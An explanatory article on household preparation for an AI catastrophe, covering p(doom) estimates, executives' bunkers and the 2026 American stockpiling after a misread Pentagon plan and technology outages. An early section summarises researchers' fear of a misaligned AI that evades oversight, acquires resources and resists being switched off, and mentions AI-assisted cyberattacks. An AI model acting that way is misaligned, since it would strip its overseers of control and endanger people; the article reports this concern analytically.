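# Preparing personally for an AI catastrophe: stockpiles, rural retreats and life under a high estimate of risk

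## What can a household prepare for, and what can it not?

Personal preparation for an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe means changing one's own household, rather than laws or technology, because one expects AI to do severe harm. Much of it is prepping, which means storing supplies, learning skills or arranging a refuge to get through a breakdown of normal services. Some people have gone further and built shelters, bought remote land, changed their plans for work and family or, like the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, stopped paying into a retirement account. In autumn 2026, after a run of technology outages and public warnings, stockpiling spread to households with no particular connection to AI.

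The phrase "AI catastrophe" covers two very different kinds of event. A survivable disruption is a severe but limited breakdown, such as a long power failure or a pandemic, that a household can get through more easily if it has prepared. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Because supplies such as bottled water help only with the first kind, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe can help a household decide what to buy only if it is clear which kind the estimate describes.

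### Why some researchers expect severe harm

Part of the concern is about people misusing AI. Criminals and states can use it to find weaknesses in computer systems, and might use it to help make a pathogen. The rest is about AI systems escaping human control, and the reasoning behind that concern takes a few more steps.

AI companies train systems to pursue objectives, and alignment research tries to make those systems behave as people intend. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that a highly capable system with an objective people didn't intend could, without hating anyone, treat them as obstacles whenever they tried to limit its resources, change its goals or switch it off. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* describes the sequence he fears, in which the system evades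 oversight, improves its own capabilities, acquires resources and builds infrastructure that depends less and less on human operators, until nobody can stop it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reproduces his post.

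The argument for a high risk of catastrophe depends heavily on AI improving itself, a step that the mathematician Klainerman (2026) disputes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He grants that programs such as AlphaEvolve already improve some of the algorithms used to train their own underlying models, but they do so under objectives and tests that people set. He sees nothing yet close to a self-sustaining acceleration, and he expects major advances in AI to remain the work of humans for the foreseeable future. He asks how an optimisation process could ever arrive at calculus or general relativity, which is a high standard. A system could fall well short of it and still be good enough at hacking and deception to be very hard to stop.

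Klainerman does think the danger of people using AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or exercise force deserves attention now. He notes that none of these uses "requires a machine with ambitions of its own". Someone who entirely rejects the extinction argument can therefore still have a reason to store water at home.

### Four kinds of outcome

Experts don't agree on which danger to put first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with only 26.8%, just ahead of the centralisation of power at 23.5%. It is more useful for a household to sort the risks by what would happen at home, and four kinds cover most of them.

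Households can prepare best for attacks or failures that stop power, payments and communications. Most would probably last between hours and weeks, and longer if an attack destroyed equipment that takes time to replace. Cards can stop working, phones can lose their signal, and the pumps that supply taps can lose power. Attacks can also disrupt the food chain. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that some British meat suppliers said their fridges heated up overnight after hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use. People with water, food, light and some cash at home can wait out a failure if it ends before their supplies run out.

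The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in November 2026 that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In a second-hand account of reporting by the news site Axios, Common Dreams wrote that top AI executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water, possibly within six to twelve months.

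*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians, which is a rough method, gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. But an event that killed 50 people anywhere in the world would count, and it would directly affect almost no household.

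An engineered pandemic would last much longer, for months at least and perhaps for years. The World Health Organization kept its COVID-19 emergency in force for more than three years. A pathogen reaches a household through contact and shared air, and the wider damage follows when sick or frightened workers stay away from farms, lorries and power stations. People can do a good deal at home to protect themselves, since each contact they avoid lowers their chance of infection and stored food lets them stay out of shops in the worst weeks. A few have considered a bioshelter, a room or tent with filtered air at slightly raised pressure to keep airborne pathogens out. But a nurse or a bus driver cannot work from home, and a household cannot make its own vaccine.

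Mass unemployment, and the unrest that might follow it, would unfold over years and might never reverse. Households would lose income first, and later face strained public services, crime or political upheaval. Stored food would help little, because it replaces a few weeks of groceries in a slump that could last a decade. Savings, low debts and a trade that employers still want would help more, although not everyone can have a scarce trade. Political dangers are harder to guard against, and a household's only private defence against authoritarian rule is to emigrate. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will slide into authoritarian rule by 2040.

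A household cannot wait out extinction or a permanent loss of control by storing supplies. Either might come through a pathogen, weapons or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. If AI kills everyone, supplies might at most delay a household's death by some weeks. If people survive under systems they cannot overrule, stored food would not give them any more control. A household can only help make these outcomes less likely, through its members' votes, work and donations, and one household's contribution is usually tiny.

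These outcomes can overlap. A month without power would bring unrest, and a bad enough pandemic could cause such a power failure. On the first evening of a blackout, nobody at home can tell whether the cause is a fallen line, a criminal gang or the start of something much worse. Basic supplies such as tinned food, at least, would be useful in each case.

### What p(doom) measures

People who worry about AI often sum up their fear as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. It covers only existential catastrophe, so it doesn't measure the risk of lesser disruptions, such as a fortnight without electricity.

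An estimate also means little without a time span and a definition of the outcome, and some people attach conditions to theirs. Soares gave his figure in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, and Hubinger gave his in the September post. Klainerman reports two more, one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one at second hand from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of AI researchers in a large 2023 survey with those of the audience at a Harvard event.

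| Who | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | AI causes human extinction | Less than a decade | None | Above 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
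| The same | The same | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| Median Harvard attendee, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | The question included the word "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

People who hold the same view of the risk can give very different probabilities if they have different time spans in mind. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet, were constant. A 10% risk over a decade would then be about 1.05% a year, and would reach roughly 54% by 2100. The real rate would probably vary, but without a date nobody can tell whether Irving's 50% is closer to Soares's position or to Hubinger's.

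Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. Williams's 70% applies to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had an even chance of arriving and would remove the danger completely, his overall figure would be 35%. The experts' answers for 2100 are five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

The questions also cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's question includes a disaster that leaves nearly nine people in ten alive, which is far short of extinction, but excludes a loss of control in which few people die. The 2023 question included that outcome.

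Even after allowing for all this, a large disagreement remains. An AI-caused extinction that took less than five years would also meet the institute's test, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider it more likely than the broader catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, where AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert puts the probability of that broader catastrophe at 5% by 2050. Soares gives extinction alone more than ten times that probability, in less than half the time. Hubinger's figure is more than double the experts' median.

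These figures are personal judgements, and they vary widely. Soares and Hubinger know the subject well, but people who already think that AI may kill everyone are more likely to spend their careers on the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that changes in wording shift the answers substantially. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap between its answers and the researchers' 5%. The researchers' mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

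A household won't find one agreed probability to plan around, since experts disagree even on much narrower questions. In 2025 a quarter of one panel gave an 81% likelihood that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI announced such a solution in September 2026, though Klainerman cites mathematicians who found discrepancies between the argument and its computer-checked version.

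### The attacks of 2026

Attacks on everyday services, at least, have recent precedents. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, including some that used AI agents, which are models that plan the steps of an attack, use hacking tools and adapt to the results. IBTimes UK reported that some of the incidents compromised organisations' systems or interrupted their services, though they exploited weaknesses that were already known. On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the UK's state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attack and took its online services down, but regular payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled", while his office would say only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister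 says* (Martin, 2026) reported that the government named no suspect and did not say which agency had made the assessment. The website for Universal Credit, a benefit with 8.4 million recipients, came back on 2 December, but LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person.

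## What have AI researchers and technology executives done?

Some technology executives were preparing for disaster a decade before the attacks of 2026. AI was rarely their only stated reason, and several gave no reason.

### Altman, Hoffman and Thiel

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described his preparations to The New Yorker in 2016. After mentioning racing cars and rented planes as hobbies, he said "I prep for survival", as quoted by SFist (2016). The Atlantic's *It’s a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper*, from May 2023, lists his supplies as guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and Israeli military gas masks. He also had a large piece of land in Big Sur, a thinly populated stretch of the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

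The dangers Altman had in mind were very contagious viruses, nuclear war and AI "that attacks us". Futurism emphasizes a lab-made virus, and most of the items on the list suit a pandemic or a nuclear attack better than an attack by AI. Potassium iodide, for instance, protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine and has no other use in a disaster. Yet Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents the same stockpile as a precaution against "AI-inflicted armageddon". The list comes from Altman himself and is now ten years old.

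A few months after that interview, The New Yorker's Evan Osnos asked Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, how many of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad. His answer, reproduced in New Savanna's *Survivalism among the super-rich, the 1% of the 1%* (2017), was "I would guess fifty-plus per cent". Hoffman immediately added that the decision went alongside buying a holiday home, so his figure includes people who would have bought the house anyway. Domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) reports that the billionaires worried about a backlash against Silicon Valley as AI took people's jobs, so their fear was more of angry people than of AI getting out of control.

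Others have repeated Hoffman's guess, often with changes. Within days, domain-b described the hideaway as something "like an underground bunker". The Independent credited the figure to a different man, Steve Huffman, the head of the discussion site Reddit, and The Morning Telegraph extended it to nearly half of the world's super-rich. Stacy (2026), in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, quotes Hoffman accurately but uses his guess as the first piece of evidence for a "documented, global, accelerating industry". All four articles rely on one man's estimate of what his peers had bought, so together they are no stronger evidence than the original interview.

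Huffman told Osnos that he had motorcycles, guns, ammunition and food, and expected to stay in his house for a while. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, told Osnos that he had bought five wooded acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest and taken generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition there. Hot Air's *Doomsday prep for the super rich* (2017) shows that his motive for this rural retreat was political. He bought the land during the 2016 presidential campaign because he thought American society was breaking down.

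Peter Thiel, who co-founded the software company Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011. AI Newspaper Today's *Why Are Tech Billionaires Building Doomsday Bunkers?* reports that the government waived the usual years of residence under an "exceptional circumstances" provision. He owns land near Wānaka, in the South Island, where the local council refused in 2022 to let him build a lodge. Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, but she doesn't quote him saying so. Neither account gives AI as his reason.

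Buying property in New Zealand is poor evidence that someone is preparing for a catastrophe. According to NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan*, Hoffman told Osnos that the rich used "buying a house in New Zealand" as a hint that they were preparing, but a luxury estate agent told CNN that none of his clients said they were preparing for the end of the world. Some of those clients may have been discreet, and others may have just wanted a house by a lake. Bunkers are a small part of this market, and Bloomberg reported in 2018 that seven technology entrepreneurs had bought them in New Zealand, according to The Atlantic.

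### Zuckerberg's shelter and Sutskever's bunker

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, owns a 1,400-acre estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. InsideHook's *The Billionaires and Their Doomsday Bunkers* puts the land and building costs at $270 million and says that workers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The journalist Guthrie Scrimgeour, who saw the planning documents for Wired in 2023, found plans for an underground shelter with what looked like a blast-resistant door. The shelter was smaller than the vast underground city that some islanders suspected Zuckerberg was building.

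The shelter covers about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres) and has its own energy and food supplies, according to Stacy. It is larger than most family homes but much smaller than the estate's two main houses, which cover 57,000 square feet. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was just a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker. He has not publicly tied it to AI, and people on Kauai have an ordinary reason to want a shelter, since Hurricane Iniki wrecked much of the island in 1992.

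Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, plainly had AI in mind when he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the remark from *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, who relied on people who were present. Sutskever reportedly assured his colleagues that going into the bunker would be optional. Neither he nor OpenAI answered a request for comment that Fortune sent outside working hours.

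Sutskever thought his scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology for themselves. A guarded building might be some use against their spies and soldiers. One researcher who heard him gave Hao a stranger explanation, that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Hao's sources describe only a stated intention to build a bunker. Sutskever left OpenAI the following year, and there is no report that anyone started building one.

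### Researchers and founders who planned refuges

Less wealthy people have made plans too. In 2025 Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI researcher he called "Henry" to protect his identity. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* retells the interview. Henry thought there was a roughly 50% chance that within a few years AI would be advanced enough to start threatening humanity. His figure isn't comparable with those of Soares or Hubinger because it covers more than extinction. He wanted to build a bioshelter with HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, and stock it with three years of food, the equivalent of about 600 kilograms of rice for one adult.

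Henry's motive is clearer than that of anyone with a house in New Zealand, because hardly anyone would want a room like that for pleasure. But the room would protect him only from airborne pathogens.

Ulrik Horn shares Henry's concern about pathogens and has started a company, Fønix, that sells bioshelters at $39,000 each. He is particularly worried about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing immune systems might fail to recognise them. Horn told Price that AI would be able to create such organisms within five to ten years. When Price interviewed him, Fønix planned to ship its first shelters in 2026, so they had no record of use. Horn may be sincere, since someone who expected mirror bacteria might well start such a company, but he would also earn more if people believed his forecast, so it needs support from someone who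 isn't selling shelters.

The entrepreneur James Norris has built what he calls a survival sanctuary at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia. He thinks AI will lead to human extinction, and he wants development to stop until companies can prove that a superintelligent system would be safe. He also charges people for help with their own refuges. The London Futurists podcast episode *Humanity's final four years?* lists the International AI Governance Alliance and Survival Sanctuaries among the organisations he leads. His campaigning and his building are consistent if he wants both to reduce the risk of extinction and to survive lesser disasters.

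Jennifer Elliott, a data centre expert, is still planning her off-grid bunker community, and gives AI as her reason. Media and the Machine's *The Data Center Expert’s “Ride or Die” Plan for When AI Turns* describes her design, her list of the people she would take, and two possible sites she has been scouting. One is in a place where Thiel spends time.

None of these four cases is a household that has sold up and moved to the countryside because of AI. Norris comes closest, but it isn't clear that he lives at his sanctuary. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, gives his location as Bali. Holistic News also mentions Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement.

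Price also spoke to a sceptic, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad. He thinks that theories of imminent, world-changing AI come mainly from people inside the industry, many of whom live together, work together and listen to the same podcasts. He also thinks that people find it hard to give up an extreme view once their whole circle holds it. If he is right, a reporter who starts with one anxious researcher in San Francisco will quickly meet several more, and may conclude that the behaviour is common everywhere.

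Some of the people most afraid of AI have no shelter and see no point in one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2023 that a bunker, even one on Mars, "would not help the tiniest bit" in any superintelligence disaster he considered realistic. His colleague Rob Bensinger said they expect systems far more intelligent than people to consume all the matter in the solar system for their own purposes. Yudkowsky said he spent little energy on milder disasters that would leave survivors, and that nobody he considered knowledgeable about AI was prepping.

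That last claim seems to conflict with Sutskever's talk of a bunker in the same year because the two men were picturing different events. A bunker could conceivably protect scientists from a hostile government, and Henry's filters could conceivably protect him from a virus, but Yudkowsky expects something that no one survives. So a very high p(doom) may make a person less likely to prepare at home. Preparation depends more on how much of the danger the person thinks a household could survive.

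### What bunker sellers say about their customers

People who sell shelters hear from many more buyers than journalists do. In 2023, The Atlantic asked Ron Hubbard, who runs Atlas Survival Shelters in Texas, whether any customer had given AI as a motive, and he replied, "I don't think a single person has brought up AI". A technology billionaire who had recently hired him hadn't mentioned it either. Hubbard's bunkers cost from several thousand dollars to millions, and his typical buyer was a man of 60 who had sold a business for $30 million and bought a ranch. J. C. Cole, who was developing farms and shelters for paying members, had a list of 13 looming disasters and told the magazine he wasn't worrying about AI because he expected a banking crash first.

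The sellers' accounts had changed by October 2026, when Newsweek interviewed several of them. Vesti.bg's *ИИ, войни и масови безредици* relayed the interviews in Bulgarian. Hubbard now said that AI could drive big sales, as COVID-19, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and illegal immigration had since 2020. Naomi Corbi of Strategically Armored & Fortified Environments, which builds fortified homes, said that AI was coming up much more often in conversations with clients. Elbalad News' *الذكاء الاصطناعي وحرب إيران.. لماذا يُجهّز الأثرياء ملاجئ يوم القيامة؟*, which covers the same interviews in Arabic, also includes Dante Vicino of Vivos, which sells places in shared shelters. He said that concern about AI and about world politics had reached a critical point. A place in Vivos's 80-person shelter in Indiana costs $50,000, with discounts for people who have useful skills.

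The change in Hubbard's answer is some evidence, because the same man in the same trade gave both answers three years apart, but it doesn't show that AI caused many sales. Corbi said that clients often bring up three or four fears in one conversation, such as Iran, the electricity grid, another pandemic and AI. A customer with all four worries would probably buy the same shelter even without the worry about AI. The Atlantic made a similar point in 2023, noting that a nuclear bomb does the same damage whether a foreign leader or a rogue machine launches it.

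Hubbard's explanations for rising sales also follow the news. In March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, he credited the war with a tenfold rise in orders, according to The Washington Times (2026). In November, after the midterm elections, he said sales had jumped again because conservatives like him felt they had lost their country, in a clip that Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите* reproduces. Both explanations may be true of some buyers, but they were also timely publicity.

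Bunker sellers have an interest in reporting a boom, and outsiders have trouble checking their claims. Hubbard said in March that two members of President Trump's cabinet had commissioned bunkers from him. Particle.news' *Bunker Maker’s Claim of Trump Cabinet Clients Draws DOJ Denial* (2026) reported that the fact-checking site Snopes could not corroborate this and that the Justice Department called it "completely false". Particle.news also describes the tenfold rise as a rise in inquiries, while The Washington Times describes it as a rise in orders. Inquiries are weaker evidence of demand because people who inquire may not buy. Atlas put its average sales at about $2 million a month early in 2026. If its shelters sold for an average of $100,000, that would be 20 a month in a country with more than 130 million households.

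Other firms provide even less data. The head of Bunker Building Consulting, in Massachusetts, told Newsweek that the growth in interest was undeniable but that he had no exact figure. Curran and Cameron (2026) reported in *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers* that Jonathan Rawles, who co-founded Survival Realty, a website for remote properties, spoke in November of a "surge in interest", which he attributed to worries about vulnerable computer networks. Interest in a property website includes people who browse without buying.

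The published cases may understate what the very rich have done. Brian Camden of Hardened Structures, in Virginia, told Newsweek that most of his clients were millionaires and billionaires and that he dealt mainly with their lawyers, so their shelters seldom become public. At the cheaper end of the market, someone who expects an AI cyberattack may never call a bunker company, because any supermarket sells a few weeks' worth of water and tinned food for far less than the price of a shelter.

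## Why did households start stockpiling in 2026?

American supermarkets and warehouse stores noticed a change in what customers were buying towards the end of October 2026. Costco's finance chief, Gary Millerchip, told Bloomberg that customers had started buying more rice, canned goods, water, paper products, batteries and generators, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions*. The outages in that headline came about two weeks later, so they can explain why the buying continued and grew, but not why it started. The most likely cause is a military plan that people misread.

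### The Pentagon plan and the blackout rumour

In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI, and Hubinger published his post about the danger. None of the big retailers that described the buying in November attributed it to these warnings from inside the AI companies.

On 30 September the US defence chief, Pete Hegseth, launched FORTRESS America, a programme to keep military bases running if an attack takes down the civilian power grid. Its target for bases to operate for at least 90 days without outside support alarmed people. The target became public on 25 October, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πεντάγωνο* (2026), which is within days of the first reports of unusual buying. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) quotes a typical reaction on TikTok: "What's the government know that they're not telling us?"

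By mid-November the 90 days had become a rumour of a nationwide blackout starting on 17 November. The Pentagon directive does not mention shutting down civilian power, as *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* explains. The date came from a one-minute test of the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts television and radio. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has to run such a test at least every three years and had announced this one in September.

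Some people deliberately made the rumour worse. Someone altered footage of President Trump's 9 November news conference so that he seemed to announce the blackout, and the account that shared it also promoted cryptocurrency, as Watford reports in *Outages, alerts new fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*. A fake screenshot of a Trump post telling Americans to store 90 days of supplies and take their cash out of the bank got millions of views, according to Hindustan Times' *Fact check*. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) carried PolitiFact's rebuttal on the day itself.

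The rumour was false, but a sensible person who looked it up would have found several facts that seemed to support it. The 90-day plan existed, the alert test was on the date the rumour gave, and Trump had declared a national emergency over the power grid on 26 August because foreign-made equipment might contain hidden means of access.

Conflicting official advice added to the confusion. The UK launched its "Be Ready" campaign in October and suggested that households keep three days of supplies. The European Commission recommends the same amount, and Germany, Norway and Japan had their own campaigns. American officials mostly gave the opposite advice. Trump said on 2 November that nobody needed to stock up, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later agreed. Vice President JD Vance also told people not to rush out for food and water, but said in the same interview that "you have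 to be prepared for everything". Dan Bongino, a former deputy director of the FBI, had urged Americans to take the stockpiling warnings seriously.

The European campaigns advised households to keep enough supplies for a storm or a short power failure. Because several governments gave this advice in the same season, people on TikTok took it as evidence that the governments all knew about something.

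### Six days of failures

Then several large computer systems failed within a week. Watford gives the dates.

- **12–14 November:** a Microsoft outage cut people off from Outlook email and other business software.
- **13 November:** the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country.
- **16 November:** several large banks had technical trouble, and Chase customers struggled to transfer money.
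- **17 November:** Apple services went down, and so did an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service.

The last two failures happened on the day of the rumoured blackout. CNN had also reported on the 16th that, according to US intelligence, Iran was developing plans for a possible radioactive or chemical attack in Washington. Iran denied this.

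Microsoft and government officials attributed the failures to separate causes. Microsoft described a technical network problem, and the FAA blamed a contractor's work on a router upgrade in Arkansas. On 18 November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told lawmakers that the failures came from separate maintenance problems and technical changes, according to Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026), which retells a Washington Post report. The article also cites Whitney Phillips, who studies information politics at the University of Oregon, as saying that uncertainty leads people to connect unrelated events.

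Clayton's account is plausible, since big systems fail fairly often and a few failures will sometimes happen in the same week. But a shopper that week who had a grounded flight and a broken bank app, and had seen a video predicting exactly this, could respond by buying some water at little cost.

### What the sales figures measure

Other outlets most often repeated a figure from Survival Frog, an American retailer of emergency food and radios, whose chief executive told Axios that sales had jumped 450% (Lotz, 2026, *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*). CNBC reported a similar figure for the whole trade from Consumer Edge, which tracks consumer spending, and the Bosnian news site Mondo retells CNBC's report. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* adds figures for ordinary goods from the market research firm Circana.

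| What rose | Rise | Period | Compared with | Who supplied the figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at emergency-supply shops | About 400% | 12–17 November | Same days in 2025 | Consumer Edge | CNBC, via Mondo |
| Survival Frog's sales | 450% | 27 October–16 November | "Prior weeks" | Its chief executive | Axios (Lotz) |
| Sales of water-purifying tablets | 154% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier | Circana | CBS News |
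| Sales of disinfecting wipes | 72% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier | Circana | CBS News |
| Costco's comparable US sales, without petrol | 8.1% | October | A year earlier | Costco | Reuters, via ConsumerAffairs |
| The same | 11–12% | Last week of October | A year earlier | Estimate by Mizuho Securities | ConsumerAffairs |
| US gun sales | About 8% | October | A year earlier | The firearms trade association | CNBC, via Mondo |

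The two largest rises come from a small trade. If a shop goes from selling ten water filters a week to fifty, its sales have risen 400%, but at most forty extra households have bought one. Neither report includes sales in dollars. Survival Frog's chief executive didn't say how many earlier weeks he was comparing with, and he benefits if people believe everyone else is buying. He also said most recent buyers were new customers, which would be better evidence that stockpiling is spreading if someone outside the company could check it.

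Consumer Edge is more independent, since it doesn't sell water filters. But its figure covers only the six days of the outages, so it probably caught the peak. Online search figures have the same problem of small starting numbers. Mondo reports that YouTube searches for survival videos rose by more than 5,000%, which can only happen when hardly anyone was searching before. Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages* reports that Google searches for "emergency supplies" rose by 300% over a month, but people can search without buying anything.

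Costco's much smaller percentages probably represent more money. The chain takes in more than $3 billion a week in the United States, so if growth really rose from about 8% to 11 or 12%, the difference is roughly $100 million a week. Some of that was surely early holiday shopping or bargain hunting, as ConsumerAffairs points out. Costco and Walmart also have less reason to exaggerate than a survival shop does, because selling some extra water hardly affects their results.

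Walmart said on 19 November that customers were buying more propane, bottled water and camping gear. Steven Shemesh, a retail analyst at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, told CBS News that the increase was too small to make a difference to a company of Walmart's size. Tractor Supply, a chain of rural and farm stores, said that sales of generators, liquid storage tanks and propane accessories were growing faster than those of its other product groups for the first time. *'Doomsday prepping' spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the retailers published in The Straits Times, quotes Shemesh's colleague Nik Modi, who called the effect a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of product.

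Costco's generators became a symbol of the rush. Mizuho counted 21 of the 26 higher-priced models as sold out online, including a Kohler that cost about $7,000. ConsumerAffairs dates the count to Sunday 15 November, and CBS News also reports that the generators were sold out on a Sunday night that week. Black Enterprise dates the same count to the start of November, before the outages, but this is probably a mistake. The count doesn't show how many people wanted generators, since a model can also sell out because Costco had only a few in stock.

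The dates in the table show that stockpiling picked up before the outages. Sales of purifying tablets more than doubled in Circana's four weeks to 1 November, which ended eleven days before Microsoft's trouble began. Survival Frog's rise started on 27 October, two days after the 90-day target became public, and its chief executive credited the Pentagon plan and the European advice. The outages then seemed to partly confirm the rumour, and spending at the specialist shops shot up.

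These figures are all American and none runs past 17 November, so they can't show whether households elsewhere did the same or whether the buying lasted. Earlier rushes faded. Derrick James, who makes videos about preparedness in rural Maine, says in *Preppers aren't afraid of an outage* (Diaz, 2026) that interest in his subject is cyclical and rose in the same way after Hurricane Katrina and during COVID-19. *'These are just ordinary people'* (Summers, 2024) reports that calls and emails to a Kansas City bunker company jumped by 500 to 600% when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 but had levelled off by 2024.

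### How many Americans were preparing already?

Stockpiling was common in the United States long before people misread a Pentagon plan. Chris Ellis, an army colonel who researches disaster preparedness, used FEMA household data to estimate that the country had more than 20 million preppers, about 6% of the population and about twice as many as in 2017. He defines a prepper as someone who could survive independently for 30 days, according to The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse*.

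Ellis's test measures what people have at home but not why. A farming family with a well and a full freezer might pass without ever worrying about the end of the world, while someone who bought three days of water in November because of a TikTok video would fail.

Looser definitions give much larger numbers. About a third of American adults were spending money on preparation in 2023, according to a survey by the comparison site Finder described in Marketplace's *In uncertain times, the prepper supply business is booming* (2024). They spent around $11 billion in a year, or roughly $125 each, which is enough for extra food and household supplies but not a bunker. In November 2026 Ron Hubbard, who sells shelters at Atlas Survival Shelters, put the number of preppers at 80 million, as Fox LA's *'Doomsday' preppers stock up on emergency supplies amid concerns over cyber outages* reported. That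 is close to a third of adults, so he may have been counting everyone who buys anything. Comparing his figure with Ellis's 20 million would wrongly suggest that the movement had quadrupled.

Michael Mills, a British lecturer who has studied preppers for more than a decade, distinguishes ordinary emergency readiness from prepping, which usually means preparing for weeks or months of disruption. He told Lotz that some people were now taking up "lightweight versions" of prepping. Most of the new buyers probably fit that description, though nobody has published a count.

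### How much of this was about AI?

People who explained why they were stockpiling usually gave AI as one worry among several. Their accounts are more useful than sales figures, which can't show motive because someone who fears a rogue AI buys the same bottled water as someone who fears a badly tested software update.

Teri Brown, who lives near Denver, and her husband started freeze-drying food and filling two 55-gallon water tanks a couple of months before the outages. WXXI News' *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* lists her reasons as the electrical grid, AI and political unrest. Krystal Christensen, who gives preparedness advice online as the "Queen of Doomsday", told Axios that families had seen lockdowns, broken supply chains, oil crises and inflation, but didn't mention AI in that list. Modi traced the buying to the Pentagon directive and the official campaigns, while Mills described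 modern prepping as a reaction to uncertainty in general. Walker, writing on 2 November, listed AI alongside the possibility of renewed war with Iran, money worries and the midterm elections.

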